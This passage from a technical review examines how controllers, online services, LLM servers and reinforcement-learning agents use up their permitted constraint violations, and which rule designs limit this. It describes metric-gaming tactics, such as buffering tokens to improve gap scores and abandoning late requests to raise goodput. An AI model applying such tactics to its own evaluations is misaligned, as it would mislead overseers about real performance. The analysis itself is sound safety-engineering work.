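Shi and colleagues suggest making the feedback depend on severity as a next step. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, for simulated systems meant to represent safety problems. They call the weakness of the ordinary update "severity-blindness". They start from a similar rule that counts a failure whenever a prediction error exceeds the margin, but they count each failure as $1+\beta c$ instead of 1, where $c$ is the severity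 of any resulting violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a weight chosen by the designer.

The long-run violation rate is then provably at most $\alpha$, and the average severity at most $\alpha/\beta$. With a limit $\alpha$ of 10% and a weight $\beta$ of 5, for example, average severity can't exceed 0.02. A severe violation uses up more of the allowance than a mild one, so the controller has to make fewer errors afterwards.

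Wu and colleagues tested this on tasks in which leaving the safe region improved performance. The table shows results for a simulated car on a hill. Lower task scores are better.

| Update rule | Limit | Violation rate | Average severity | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts failures | 10% | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Weights failures by severity | 10% | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
| Counts failures | 1% | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |

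Weighting by severity cut both the number of violations and the total harm. Most of the reduction in harm came from fewer violations, since the average violation became only about 18% less severe. A stricter limit may be a simpler remedy. In the last row, the ordinary rule with a 1% limit had fewer violations, less harm and a slightly better task score than the severity-weighted rule with a 10% limit.

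The ordinary rule also left much of its allowance unused on this task, with a violation rate of 23% against a limit of 50%. It steers the share of prediction failures towards the limit, and many of those failures are harmless because the system turned out safer than predicted. Whether a controller uses up its violations therefore depends on whether its feedback counts violations or events that only sometimes cause them.

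### Controllers that stayed far below their limits

Before engineers used this kind of feedback, many stochastic controllers violated their constraints much less often than they were allowed to. These controllers plan with a model of random disturbances and aim to keep the probability of a violation below a limit. That probability is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so designers used approximations that erred on the side of overestimating it.

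Schildbach and colleagues worked on one such approximation, in which the controller draws random futures, called scenarios, and looks for a plan that satisfies the constraint in all of them. Using more scenarios makes the plan more cautious. For a small example with a 10% limit, earlier theory required about 400 scenarios. With that many, the controller violated the constraint in about 0.05% of steps, one two-hundredth of its allowance.

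Their own analysis showed that far fewer scenarios would be enough. Under their assumptions, the expected violation rate in the next step is at most $\rho/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of scenarios and $\rho$ depends on the structure of the problem. In the example, $\rho$ is 2, so 19 scenarios give a bound of 10%. In a simulation of 10,000 steps, the actual violation rate was 9.87%.

This controller doesn't look at past violations, so no feedback pulls it towards the limit. It ended up there because the researchers chose the smallest number of scenarios that the limit allowed, and because the behaviour that best met its objective lay near the edge of the permitted region. The earlier controllers had the same incentive to approach the edge, but excess caution in their design kept them from reaching it. A low violation rate may therefore result more from cautious mathematics in the design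 than from a lack of benefit in violating the constraint.

Ghosh, Cortes-Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Relaxation based Non-Conservative Chance Constrained Stochastic MPC*, give two reasons why controllers violate constraints less often than allowed, besides enforcing the stricter, conditional version of a chance constraint. Many controllers do not adjust for how few violations have occurred so far. If a controller only ever tightens its constraints, its plans never include a violation, so violations happen only by chance.

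*Iterative Learning Economic Model Predictive Control* (Long, Xie and Liu, 2018) describes a simulated chemical reactor in which profit alone seems to keep the controller at a limit. The inflow of one ingredient could reach 5 at any moment but had to average at most 1. The controller repeated the task 15 times, improving with each run, and had no rule to push the average upwards. It learned to make the inflow swing up and down, which produced more of the desired chemical, and the average inflow still converged to 1.

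This is only weak evidence that the controller learned to use up its allowance. The first run already used the full allowance by holding the inflow steady at 1, so the controller learned better timing instead. The cap also applied to an ingredient, not to violations of a safety condition.

### When violations cause wear

Batteries are a closer parallel to safety, because charging them too full or draining them too far can shorten their lives. Ghosh and colleagues designed a controller for a battery in a small electricity grid with solar panels. The controller has to keep the battery's charge within a set range except for a permitted share of the time. It widens the range it plans with when violations have been rarer than the limit allows, and narrows it when they have been too frequent.

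The designers also made violations more likely between 16:00 and 21:00, when extra battery power saves the most money. Businesses often pay a charge based on their highest draw from the grid, plus an additional charge for peaks during those hours.

Ghosh and colleagues designed their controller to bring the violation rate to the limit, and they prove that it converges there if, whenever the rate is too low, the controller can choose an action that is certain to cause a violation at the next step. Real batteries don't always allow this, so in practice the method encourages convergence but doesn't guarantee it. In simulations covering a year, they report lower electricity costs than with two other controllers and "minimal adverse effects" on the battery's lifetime. An extra step in the program prevents extreme charging and discharging, which limits how bad each violation can be.

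Wind turbines seem likely to show the same behaviour. Schildbach and colleagues cite them as a system suited to average limits, because high stress in the blades must not occur too often if the turbine is to last as long as planned. A controller that used up a stress allowance to harvest more power would raise revenue but shorten the turbine's life.

However, research on wind-farm control often makes reducing fatigue part of the controller's objective instead of setting a budget for it. *Model predictive controllers for reduction of mechanical fatigue in wind farms* (Riverso, Mancini and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the wind is strong enough to meet the power demand and divides the work between turbines to minimise mechanical stress. *Quasi-static closed-loop wind-farm control for combined power and fatigue optimization* (2023) describes a controller that optimises power and fatigue together.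 In both designs, every reduction in stress improves the controller's score, whereas a controller with a budget would gain nothing from reducing stress below the limit.

A budget for turbines would also have to measure how severe the high-stress moments are, not only how often they occur. Fatigue damage rises steeply with the size of each stress cycle, so a turbine could stay within a 5% limit on time under high stress and still wear out early if those moments were severe enough.

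## Do online services and networks use up their permitted failures?

Many do, usually because their operators planned it that way. Google lets developers keep releasing new software while a service has not used up its permitted failures. Programs that plan network traffic can save money by moving it into hours that don't count toward the bill, and some language model servers score better by neglecting requests that are already late.

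### Error budgets

*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, defines the usual terms. A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measurement of a service, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that measurement, such as 99.9%. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that sets consequences for missing a target, such as a rebate or a penalty.

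The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective permits. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so an objective of 99.9% permits 43.2 minutes of failure. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because a worldwide service is rarely down everywhere at once. A service with a 99.99% objective that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them.

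Both ways of counting group together very different failures. A service could use its 43.2 minutes in one long outage or in 2,592 failures of one second each. If the budget resets every month (a fixed window), the service could fail for 86.4 minutes in a row, half before the reset and half after. Google compares two faults in a contacts app. One stops profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Engineers would fix the first promptly, but for the second they might shut down the whole service, which would use far more of the error budget than the leak itself.

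The definition of a failure matters too. Google once scheduled regular maintenance outages for the website where advertisers manage their campaigns. It counted these as planned downtime, which its usual measure of risk excludes.

### Spending failures on new releases

Every new version of a program may cause an outage. Google judges developers largely on how fast they release software and reliability engineers on how stable it is, so the two groups often disagree about how much risk to take. They use an error budget to settle the disagreement. Product managers set an objective for each quarter, a monitoring system measures the result, and developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget remains. If a service may fail 0.001% of its queries in a quarter and one fault makes 0.0002% of them fail, that fault uses 20% of the budget. When the budget runs out, releases stop for a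 while and engineers work on testing and resilience.

Google treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. It wants to exceed the target, "but not by much", because extra reliability takes money and time away from new features. In its example of a service with $1 million in revenue, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in about $900. If the improvement costs more than that, the company does better by keeping the 99.9% target and using the downtime it allows.

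Google says developers become more careful as the budget shrinks, because another failure could delay their own launch. This works only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. A warehouse vehicle under a whole-run chance constraint has the opposite incentive, because further violations bring no extra penalty once its run has exceeded the threshold. A team struggling to release new features may also choose to loosen its reliability objective, which a trained agent usually can't do.

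Using the budget for releases leaves less for accidents. Network outages and data centre failures also count against it, so a team that has used most of its budget may have to stop releasing software because of a fault it didn't cause. Google describes the policy but doesn't say how much of their budgets its services use.

### Outages on purpose

Google has also used up permitted failures by causing them. Its Chubby service helps programs on many machines coordinate access to shared resources. Marc Alvidrez writes in the same book that Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began to build services that couldn't work without it. When Chubby did fail, those services failed too, and users often noticed.

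Google's reliability engineers decided that Chubby should meet its objective without greatly exceeding it. If real failures haven't used up the allowance by a certain point in the quarter, the engineers take the service down themselves. This exposes unsafe dependencies soon after teams add them. Google's general reason is that people build on the service they actually get rather than the one they were promised.

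Google Cloud describes a similar problem with servers meant only for testing. The servers' support agreement allowed them to be down for 48 hours before anyone had to start repairs. But experimental services that used the servers gradually became important, and a few hours of downtime then caused "widespread consternation". Google now runs a planned outage of these servers every quarter.

These cases differ from that of a vehicle that takes shortcuts to deliver more parcels, because nobody profits directly from the failures. The outages make sense because a short, controlled failure does less harm than a long one that nobody has prepared for. That argument would hardly justify driving a vehicle close to people to keep them alert.

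### Is it ever cheaper to break an agreement?

A contractual penalty charges a provider for violations, much as a multiplier penalizes them. If complying costs more than the penalty, the provider can earn more by breaking the agreement and paying.

*Energy Efficient Service Delivery in Clouds in Compliance with the Kyoto Protocol* (2012) models a cloud company deciding whether to save energy by giving customers fewer computing resources than it promised. Cutting resources further saves more energy but makes penalties more likely. In the model, the company gains by breaking the agreement until the expected penalties exceed the energy savings. The model can also include customer satisfaction, since unhappy customers may be less willing to pay for the service again.

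This shows when a breach would be profitable, but not that any provider has acted on the calculation. Google describes a more cautious practice. For a typical business service, it might promise customers 99.9% availability, with contractual penalties if it falls short, and hold itself to a stricter internal target. The difference gives engineers time to deal with problems before the company owes money.

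A change in penalties would be a better test. If a provider failed more often after its penalties fell, while demand and equipment stayed the same, it had probably been treating the penalty as the price of failing.

### Thirty-six free hours a month

Network billing is the clearest example of an exploited allowance. Cloud companies pay other networks, mostly internet service providers, to carry their traffic to users. These networks typically record the average traffic on a link in every five-minute interval. At the end of the month, they discard the highest 5% of these samples and charge for the highest one that remains, which is the 95th percentile. Value at risk applies the same idea to financial losses.

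A 30-day month has 8,640 five-minute samples, of which 432, or 36 hours, are free. If a link carries 10 gigabits per second for 36 hours and 1 gigabit per second for the rest of the month, the customer pays for 1 gigabit per second. Another five minutes at the higher rate would raise the billed rate to 10 gigabits per second.

Each link can be in its free period only 5% of the time, but 20 links can take turns so that one of them is in its free period at every moment of the month ($20 \times 432 = 8{,}640$).

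Suppose a company has to send a constant 100 gigabits per second over 20 links. If it sends 5 over each, it pays for 100 in total. It could instead run one link at full capacity at a time and spread the remaining traffic evenly over the other 19. With $N$ links of capacity $C$ and a demand of $D$, the total billed traffic is then

$$\frac{N\,(D-C)}{N-1}$$

provided that $N$ is 20 or more and $C$ is no larger than $D$. The saving depends on how much spare capacity each link has.

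| Capacity of each link | Traffic on each of the other 19 links | Total billed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.74 | 94.7 |
| 40 | 3.16 | 63.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the company sends 100 gigabits per second all month and pays nothing for it. Singh (2021) explains in *Traffic Engineering in Planet-Scale Cloud Networks* that some contracts prevent this by requiring a minimum payment.

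Allowances add up in the same way when violations are dangerous. If each of 20 warehouse vehicles may be too close to people 5% of the time, the fleet can have one vehicle too close at every moment without any vehicle exceeding its allowance. Even if the vehicles use their full allowances independently, at least one is too close about 64% of the time.

### How much the free hours are worth

*Cost-effective Cloud Edge Traffic Engineering with Cascara* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a program designed to exploit these free intervals for a large cloud provider. At the start of each month, Cascara sets how much traffic the company will pay for and assigns it to the cheapest links first. When demand rises above that level, Cascara runs one or more links close to full capacity. It tends to keep using the same links until their free intervals run out, so that traffic doesn't shift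 too often. It also favours smaller links, which saves the larger ones for later peaks. If the free intervals can't cover a peak, Cascara raises the paid level.

In the cheapest plan Singh shows for one link, the billed level falls to about 15% of the link's capacity, but the link runs almost full in 5% of intervals. Carrying less than the billed level saves nothing, because the company pays for that level anyway. Basak and Shapiro's trader used a value-at-risk limit in a similar way, leaving only the worst outcomes uninsured.

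Singh calculated from a year of recorded traffic to three internet providers that Cascara would have cut the cost of those links by 55% if it could send any traffic over any link. In practice, a link has to reach the right users, and a cheap route may be slow. Restricting traffic to links at the same site, which added at most 3 milliseconds of delay, reduced the savings to 21% overall, with individual sites ranging from 11% to 50%.

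The same comparison included Pretium, an earlier method that minimises the CVaR of each link's traffic, which here means the average over the busiest 10% of intervals. Pretium saved 11%, compared with 55% for Cascara. Singh attributes the difference to many links on which the average is a poor guide to the 95th percentile. The average also rises whenever a link runs at full capacity, so a program that minimises it will tend not to use the free intervals.

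Percentile billing is a pricing rule, not a safety rule. The contract permits a link to run full for 36 hours, and doing so need not harm anyone. Singh notes that the savings may come out of internet providers' profits and that the industry may need to reconsider how it prices traffic. Cascara's designers wrote the strategy into the program, so its results show only how valuable a percentile allowance can be.

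### Free time that runs out too soon

Planning to use every free interval is risky when demand is hard to predict. *Oceanus* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested Cascara on three months of traffic from a Chinese content delivery network, which stores videos and other files close to users. The network had more than 2,300 nodes, or groups of servers, and the period included the 2024 Paris Olympics. Cascara achieved only 51.5% of the best possible saving, calculated with all demand known in advance. The figure was 86.1% when the simulation let every node carry exactly the traffic Cascara had planned for it.

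Several kinds of uncertainty caused the shortfall. Cascara used the previous month's demand as its forecast, but demand changed from month to month. The need for fast responses sometimes forced traffic onto nodes that were supposed to stay below their billed level. Traffic could also change after the program made a decision but before the network carried it out.

Small errors were expensive because the bill jumped once the free intervals ran out. At one node, excess traffic in 0.1% of intervals, about 45 minutes a month, raised the billed level from 10% of capacity to 72%.

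Lin and colleagues designed their own program, Oceanus, to ration the free intervals. It updates the paid level every day and divides the remaining free intervals evenly over the rest of the month. If they run out early, it chooses the nodes where another busy interval adds least to the bill. On the same replayed traffic, Oceanus achieved 79.4% of the best possible saving.

Rationing could also help a vehicle stay within its safety allowance when something unexpected happens, but the vehicle would still use the whole allowance.

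### Slowing servers down to meet a target

A company with a response-time target can sometimes save electricity without answering any request late. If it promises an answer within 1.2 seconds and its servers need only 0.8, it can slow them down. Language model servers are well suited to this because they run on graphics processors (GPUs), which use a lot of power. A processor's power consumption rises with its frequency and with the square of its voltage, so lowering both can reduce the energy it needs for each answer.

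*Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) found that servers running large language models had at least 18% slack in their latency targets. *GreenLLM* (2025) describes a controller that sets GPU frequency separately for two phases, reading the prompt and generating the answer. It also reports that an earlier controller saved up to 45% of energy while meeting a target for 99th-percentile response time. *DualScale* (2026) applies frequency control to systems that run the two phases on separate hardware.

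A slower answer that still arrives on time isn't a violation, but a 99th-percentile target allows 1% of requests to be late. If a controller slows the servers until the 99th percentile is exactly at the target, about 1% of requests will be late, even if almost none were before. Like the heating controllers, it then uses permitted violations to save energy.

### Scores that improve when users wait longer

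Chatbots usually display each token, or fragment of text, as soon as it is ready. One common target limits the time between consecutive tokens. *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a server can improve its score on this measure by holding back tokens it has already generated.

Suppose a server produces ten tokens almost at once and the eleventh a second later. If it delivers each token immediately, the longest gap is nearly one second. If it instead releases one token every tenth of a second, the first ten last until the eleventh is ready, and no gap is longer than a tenth of a second. The score is much better, although the user receives most of the tokens later and none sooner.

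Wang and colleagues tried this with a real model. Holding tokens in a buffer made the gaps between them almost constant but didn't reduce the time users spent waiting with nothing to read. The measured delivery times were accurate, so checking the log for errors wouldn't have revealed the problem. The problem arises because each token's deadline depends on when the previous token arrived, so an early delivery makes the next deadline earlier.

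*PolyServe* (2025) points out a different weakness in targets for average speed. Providers can hold tokens back and deliver them all at once, which causes noticeable stalls but keeps the average within the target. *PolyServe* instead gives each token its own deadline, counted from the start of the request. Wang and colleagues propose similar deadlines based on how fast the user reads. With deadlines like these, delivering one token early doesn't make the next one due sooner.

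Goodput, another common score, is the number of requests per second that meet their targets. A late request adds nothing to the score, whether it finishes a second late or never. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the best strategy is to abandon requests once they are late. They didn't test this, but a simple queue shows why it would work.

Suppose a server takes one second per request, and each request must finish within three seconds of arriving. Five requests arrive together, followed by one more every second. If the server handles them in order, it finishes the first three on time, but every later request takes four or five seconds and is late. If it moves late requests to the back of the queue, only two of the original five are late, and all later requests finish on time. But the server never has a spare second for those two, so their users wait until demand falls. The server would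 finish just as many requests on time if it deleted both.

Recent schedulers use this strategy openly. *Beyond Greedy Chunking* (2026) describes one that gives late requests lower priority. Together with the scheduler's other features, this reduced the rate of missed targets by up to 53% compared with an earlier system, QoServe. Overdue requests were delayed further, which the paper describes as a reasonable trade-off. *VelServe* (2026) reports that several rules for ordering requests perform well once late requests go to the back of the queue.

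The neglected requests may come mostly from one group of users. According to *Cascade* (2026), QoServe meets more targets by favouring short requests over long ones. A long request takes more computing time but counts only once, so delaying it can make room for several short ones. Similarly, the optimal two-route policy concentrated its violations on the day shift because each unit of cost earned the most reward there.

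The tuning method in *Improving LLM Performance Through Black-Box Online Tuning* (2026) also optimises a score that gives no credit for late requests. The paper describes a 99th-percentile target as a fairness constraint that protects a minority of users from extreme delays. The target limits late requests to 1% of the total, but it doesn't limit how long they take.

Dropping slow requests can also make response times look better, because researchers often calculate response times only from requests that finish. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) therefore also reports the completion rate, and warns that fast responses with few completions indicate "sacrificed work".

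Wang and colleagues suggest a score that credits every token, even those in late answers, and subtracts a penalty for the time the user waits. Finishing a slightly late request then usually adds to the score. But if the wait is so long that the penalty exceeds the credit, a server might again score better by dropping the request, unless the score also penalises unanswered requests.

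## Which rule designs stop an agent from exploiting the allowance?

No single rule design stops an agent from exploiting the allowance. A strict budget for each episode keeps the agent from offsetting dangerous episodes with safe ones, but the agent will often still use the whole budget. Designs that discourage the agent from using the budget usually reduce its reward.

The table compares how six designs affect spending (using the allowance because violations bring reward) and placement (putting violations where they do harm that the rule doesn't measure).

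| Design | Effect on spending | Effect on placement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict budget per episode, visible to the agent | Caps it in each episode | Stops offsetting between episodes, but not bunching within one |
| Counting violations without refunds | None below the limit | Stops safe periods from offsetting unsafe ones |
| Limits on single actions | Caps it | Can spread violations out |
| Outer limit on severity | None inside the tolerated zone | Rules out the worst violations |
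| Steeper charges | Reduce it if they apply from the first violation | Discourage long or severe violations |
| Lower stated limit | Reduces it by the margin | None |

None of them stops an agent from changing what gets counted, for instance by passing people on a side that its scanner doesn't cover.

### A budget the agent can see

To keep each episode within a budget of 25, an agent has to know how much it has already used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining budget to what the agent observes. Without discounting, the remaining budget $z_t$ starts at $d$ and falls by the cost $c_t$ of each step:

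$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t,\qquad z_0=d$$

While $z_t$ is zero or more, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once $z_t$ drops below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step. If the penalty is infinite, the best policy never exceeds the budget, as long as some policy can stay within it. Real training needs a finite penalty, however, and an agent that has already exceeded the budget gets the same penalty whatever it does next. Similarly, a vehicle that has already broken a chance constraint covering the whole run faces no additional penalty for further violations.

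In a simulated pendulum task, the agents trained this way stayed within budget in every test run, while some runs of methods with an average limit went over budget. With a double pendulum, the average-limit agents favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. In Safety Gym, a few runs still went over the strict budget. Most runs earned about as much reward as runs of a multiplier method, but a few very cautious ones lowered the average reward.

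Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, use an example to explain why an agent needs to remember how much of its safety budget it has used. A robot can take either of two paths through a hazard, and the paths cross halfway. Suppose one path uses 5 units of the budget before the crossing and 20 after it, and the other uses 20 before and 5 after. Each path uses 25 in total, but a robot that switches at the crossing may use 40. If the robot doesn't know how much it has already used, it must either always take the 5-unit path from the crossing, which may leave some of the budget unused, or risk a violation.

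The same paper proposes changing the budget during training. The budget starts strict and rises towards its final value, and a controller lowers it if costs are too high. The experiments suggest that this makes training safer. But the controller also raises the budget when costs are well below it, which may lead the agent towards using its full allowance.

An agent that remembers its past cost gives up much less reward under a strict limit. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, calculated the best achievable reward in a small example with a cost limit of 15.

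| What the limit of 15 applies to | Best reward without memory | Best reward with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of all runs | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Average cost of the worst half of runs | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of runs | 9.40 | 13.93 |

Tightening the limit from its loosest to its strictest setting reduces the reward by 37% for an agent without memory and by 7% for one with it. An agent with memory can take more risks when it has used little of its allowance and be careful when it is near the limit.

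An agent that can see its remaining budget tends to use more of it. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum agent's safety costs fell far below the limit and its performance got much worse.

### Why strict budgets are hard to plan for

In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) studied budgets that must hold at every moment of every run. They proved that a policy without memory of past cost can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even in a problem with one situation, two actions and two steps. The agent only needs to remember its total cost so far, not the full history.

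Even with this memory, finding the best policy can be hard. Suppose a vehicle with a strict budget of 25 per episode can take any of three shortcuts, as long as it stays within the budget. They use 15, 12 and 13 of the budget, and add 10, 7 and 7 to its reward. The first adds the most reward per unit of budget, but leaves too little for either of the others. The vehicle does better by taking the other two, which together add 14.

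This is the knapsack problem of fitting the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that planning under a strict budget is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. With two or more strict budgets, even finding a policy that keeps to all of them is NP-hard. An average limit avoids this difficulty because the agent can in effect take a fraction of an item. It could take the shortcut that uses 15 units of the budget in every episode and the one that uses 12 in five episodes out of six. This would add about 15.8 to its reward and use an average of 25 units per episode.

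Planning is much easier if costs have only a few possible values. If every cost is a whole number, an agent with a budget of 25 has only 26 totals to track. For finer costs, McMahan and Zhu round the running total down. If no single cost is too large, their algorithm quickly finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget. The policy it finds may exceed the budget by a small amount chosen in advance.

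### Spending what is left before the episode ends

The agent gains nothing from budget left unspent when the episode ends. Suppose a vehicle makes ten trips per episode and has a strict budget of 25, enough for exactly one shortcut. The shortcut adds 1 to the reward if the parcel is ordinary and 4 if it is urgent, but each trip has only a 5% chance of carrying an urgent parcel.

If the vehicle saves its budget for the last trip, the shortcut will be worth $0.95\times1+0.05\times4=1.15$ on average. Taking the shortcut on an earlier trip with an ordinary parcel gains only 1, so waiting is better. The tenth trip is the last, so the vehicle then takes the shortcut whatever it is carrying.

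The vehicle reaches its last trip with the budget unspent in 63% of episodes ($0.95^9$). Most violations therefore happen on that trip, and nearly all of those are for ordinary parcels. Every episode uses the full budget without exceeding it.

Stopping the episode when the budget runs out doesn't prevent the agent from exploiting the allowance. McMahan and Zhu point out that the agent keeps the reward it earned before the violation, which encourages unsafe actions. A sliding window would remove the fixed deadline, but the agent could still use its whole allowance at once.

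### Counting violations without refunds

A running total lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The "hard" measure in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds up only the excesses. If $C_k$ is the expected cost of the policy used in episode $k$ and $d$ is the limit, it is

$$\sum_k \max(C_k-d,\,0)$$

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) describes a training method in which the share of episodes with more than a small violation shrinks towards zero as training continues.

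Pandit and colleagues removed refunds in their drone and thermostat experiments. In ordinary multiplier methods, safe rounds lower the penalty for later violations. Their program instead calculates a new penalty before each round from its current estimate of the constrained quantity. The penalty is zero if the estimate is within the limit, and otherwise just large enough to bring the estimate down to the limit, up to a cap. Total violation was 6 to 9 times lower than with two methods that adjust the penalty based on past violations. The program's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy within the limit, was lower or about the same.

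They also bound regret without refunds. Otherwise a program could make up for poor rounds by exceeding the limit profitably in others.

But these measures still compare an expected cost with the limit, so they can give very different totals for similar behavior. The vehicle that alternated between the shortcut and the safe route had a total violation of 12,500 when safe episodes didn't offset violations. If it chose the route by coin toss before each episode, its total would be zero because its expected cost would always be 25, yet it would expose people to about the same number of shortcuts. To catch both patterns, the designer has to count the actual cost of each episode.

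If safe steps have negative cost, they can also offset unsafe steps in the same episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) prevents this by counting the excess at each step separately. This rule would count every second the vehicle was too close, however safe the rest of its trip was.

### Limits on single actions

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and can replace it with a safer one. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), the shield blocks actions that use the budget only once the budget has run out. Until then, penalties discourage these actions, but the agent can still take them. The last action before the block may exceed the budget, since an agent with 1 unit left can still choose an action that uses 10.

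Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the budget over the episode. If $B$ is the budget, $C_t$ the cost so far and $T$ the number of steps, the shield allows an action at step $t$ only if its cost is at most

$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}$$

The shield tightens this limit when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the first action may incur a cost of at most 0.1. If the agent keeps incurring no cost, the limit rises to 1 after 90 steps and to 10 at the last step. The total can't exceed the budget, but an agent could save its budget for one severe violation. Adding a fixed cap per action, for example 0.2, would prevent this.

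In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. Tomashevskiy compared it only with an agent that had no shield, so the results don't show whether adjusting the limit works better than keeping it fixed, and they don't include the agent's reward. With the shield, the agent's closest approach to other vehicles or the road's edge was closer in 15 of 16 comparisons, although collisions were rarer. Tomashevskiy sees this as a sign that the shield avoids needless caution. The agent had trained without the shield, so it can't have learned to exploit the shield.

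Other shields use predictions of future cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that makes the agent less likely to choose an action if its predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget. Brahmanage and Kumar estimate the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after each action, and rule out the action if that estimate exceeds the remaining budget.

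Randomness makes this harder because an action can fit the budget on average and still leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose a vehicle has 10 units left and considers an action that leads to one of two situations with equal probability. The lowest achievable future cost is 16 in the first and 0 in the second. The average is 8, so the action passes. But if the vehicle ends up in the first situation, it needs at least 16 units and has only 10, so no action is permitted.

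Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by adjusting the budget for luck. Without discounting, the new budget is

$$\delta'=V(s')+\delta-Q(s,a)$$

where $\delta$ is the old budget, $Q(s,a)$ is the lowest expected cost after choosing action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the new state $s'$. In the example, the budget becomes 18 in the bad situation and 2 in the good one. The vehicle can always continue, but the original limit now holds only on average over runs, so some pooling returns.

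Staying within the cost limit didn't always mean earning less reward. On 21 Safety Gym tasks, the budget-tracking agents trained from recorded data earned an average normalised reward of 0.38 and used 57% of the limit, while a competing method, CDT, earned 0.54 but averaged 106% of the limit. On nine driving tasks, the budget-tracking agents earned 0.69 at 81% of the limit, and CDT earned 0.42 at 80%.

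Shields can also enforce deadlines written in signal temporal logic (STL). In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026), a simulated robot had to visit a moving charger at least once in every 90-step window. Because the window slides, this rule doesn't allow the long gaps between visits that fixed windows do. The shield estimates how long the robot would need to reach the charger in the worst case and steers it there when time is short.

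The robot satisfied this rule at a rate of 99.56% during training, and a more demanding set of tasks at 95.2%. It earned less reward than a robot without these rules, and the least under the demanding set, because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned reward. The shield prevents missed deadlines but is designed to use the time they allow, favoring plans with fewer charger visits to leave more time for learning.

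### An outer limit on severity

A rule can tolerate mild violations and still forbid severe ones. A warehouse vehicle might be allowed within 1 metre of people for up to 5 seconds in total, but never within 0.5 metres. A near miss at 0.2 metres would then break the rule, however brief it was. The heating controller that tracked its violation rate had a similar outer limit, because its backup took over if the temperature left a much wider range.

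An outer limit also affects how the vehicle behaves before it reaches the tolerated zone. A vehicle that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. To stay at least 0.5 metres from a person standing still, it has to start braking 1.5 metres away. At half the speed it needs only 0.25 metres to stop, so it can wait until it is 0.75 metres away before braking. In practice, the vehicle can use the tolerated zone only when it is moving slowly.

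A vehicle may be unable to keep any minimum distance from a person who walks towards it. Limits on its own movement are easier to guarantee. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes shields that prevent collisions while limiting speed, force and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). The method builds the shield one constraint at a time, and each step rules out unsafe situations so that the next step has fewer situations to cover.

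A designer could use a shield like this to limit the vehicle to 0.3 metres per second whenever someone is within 1 metre. People could still cause a violation by walking up to the vehicle, but it would have a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 metres per second.

The agent can still use its whole allowance without breaking the outer limit. If getting closer saves time, the best policy may stay exactly 0.5 metres from people for all five seconds. None of the experiments discussed here tests whether trained agents do this.

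### Charges that rise faster than the violation

Suppose an agent must stay at least 1 metre away, and each second's shortfall in distance counts against a budget. One second at 0.2 metres then uses as much of the budget as eight seconds at 0.9 metres. If the designer squares the shortfall, it uses as much as 64 seconds at 0.9 metres. Squaring gives the agent more reason to avoid near misses, but the agent may spend much longer slightly too close.

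The charge for a violation can also grow the longer it lasts. If the first second adds 1, the next adds 2 and so on, five consecutive seconds add up to 15, while five separate seconds add up to 5. An agent could reset the charge by backing away for one second. To prevent this, the designer can reset the charge only after a minimum period of safety, like the one in the resilience formula.

The best support for steeper penalties comes from financial theory, where limits based on concave utility restrain traders whom a CVaR limit doesn't. There is little evidence from trained agents. Sootla and colleagues varied the size of the penalty for exceeding a strict budget. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more such runs. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, since ordinary scores lay between 0 and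 1, and note that the differences were small. Harsh penalties may also make agents hesitate near the limit, as language model agents seemed to do.

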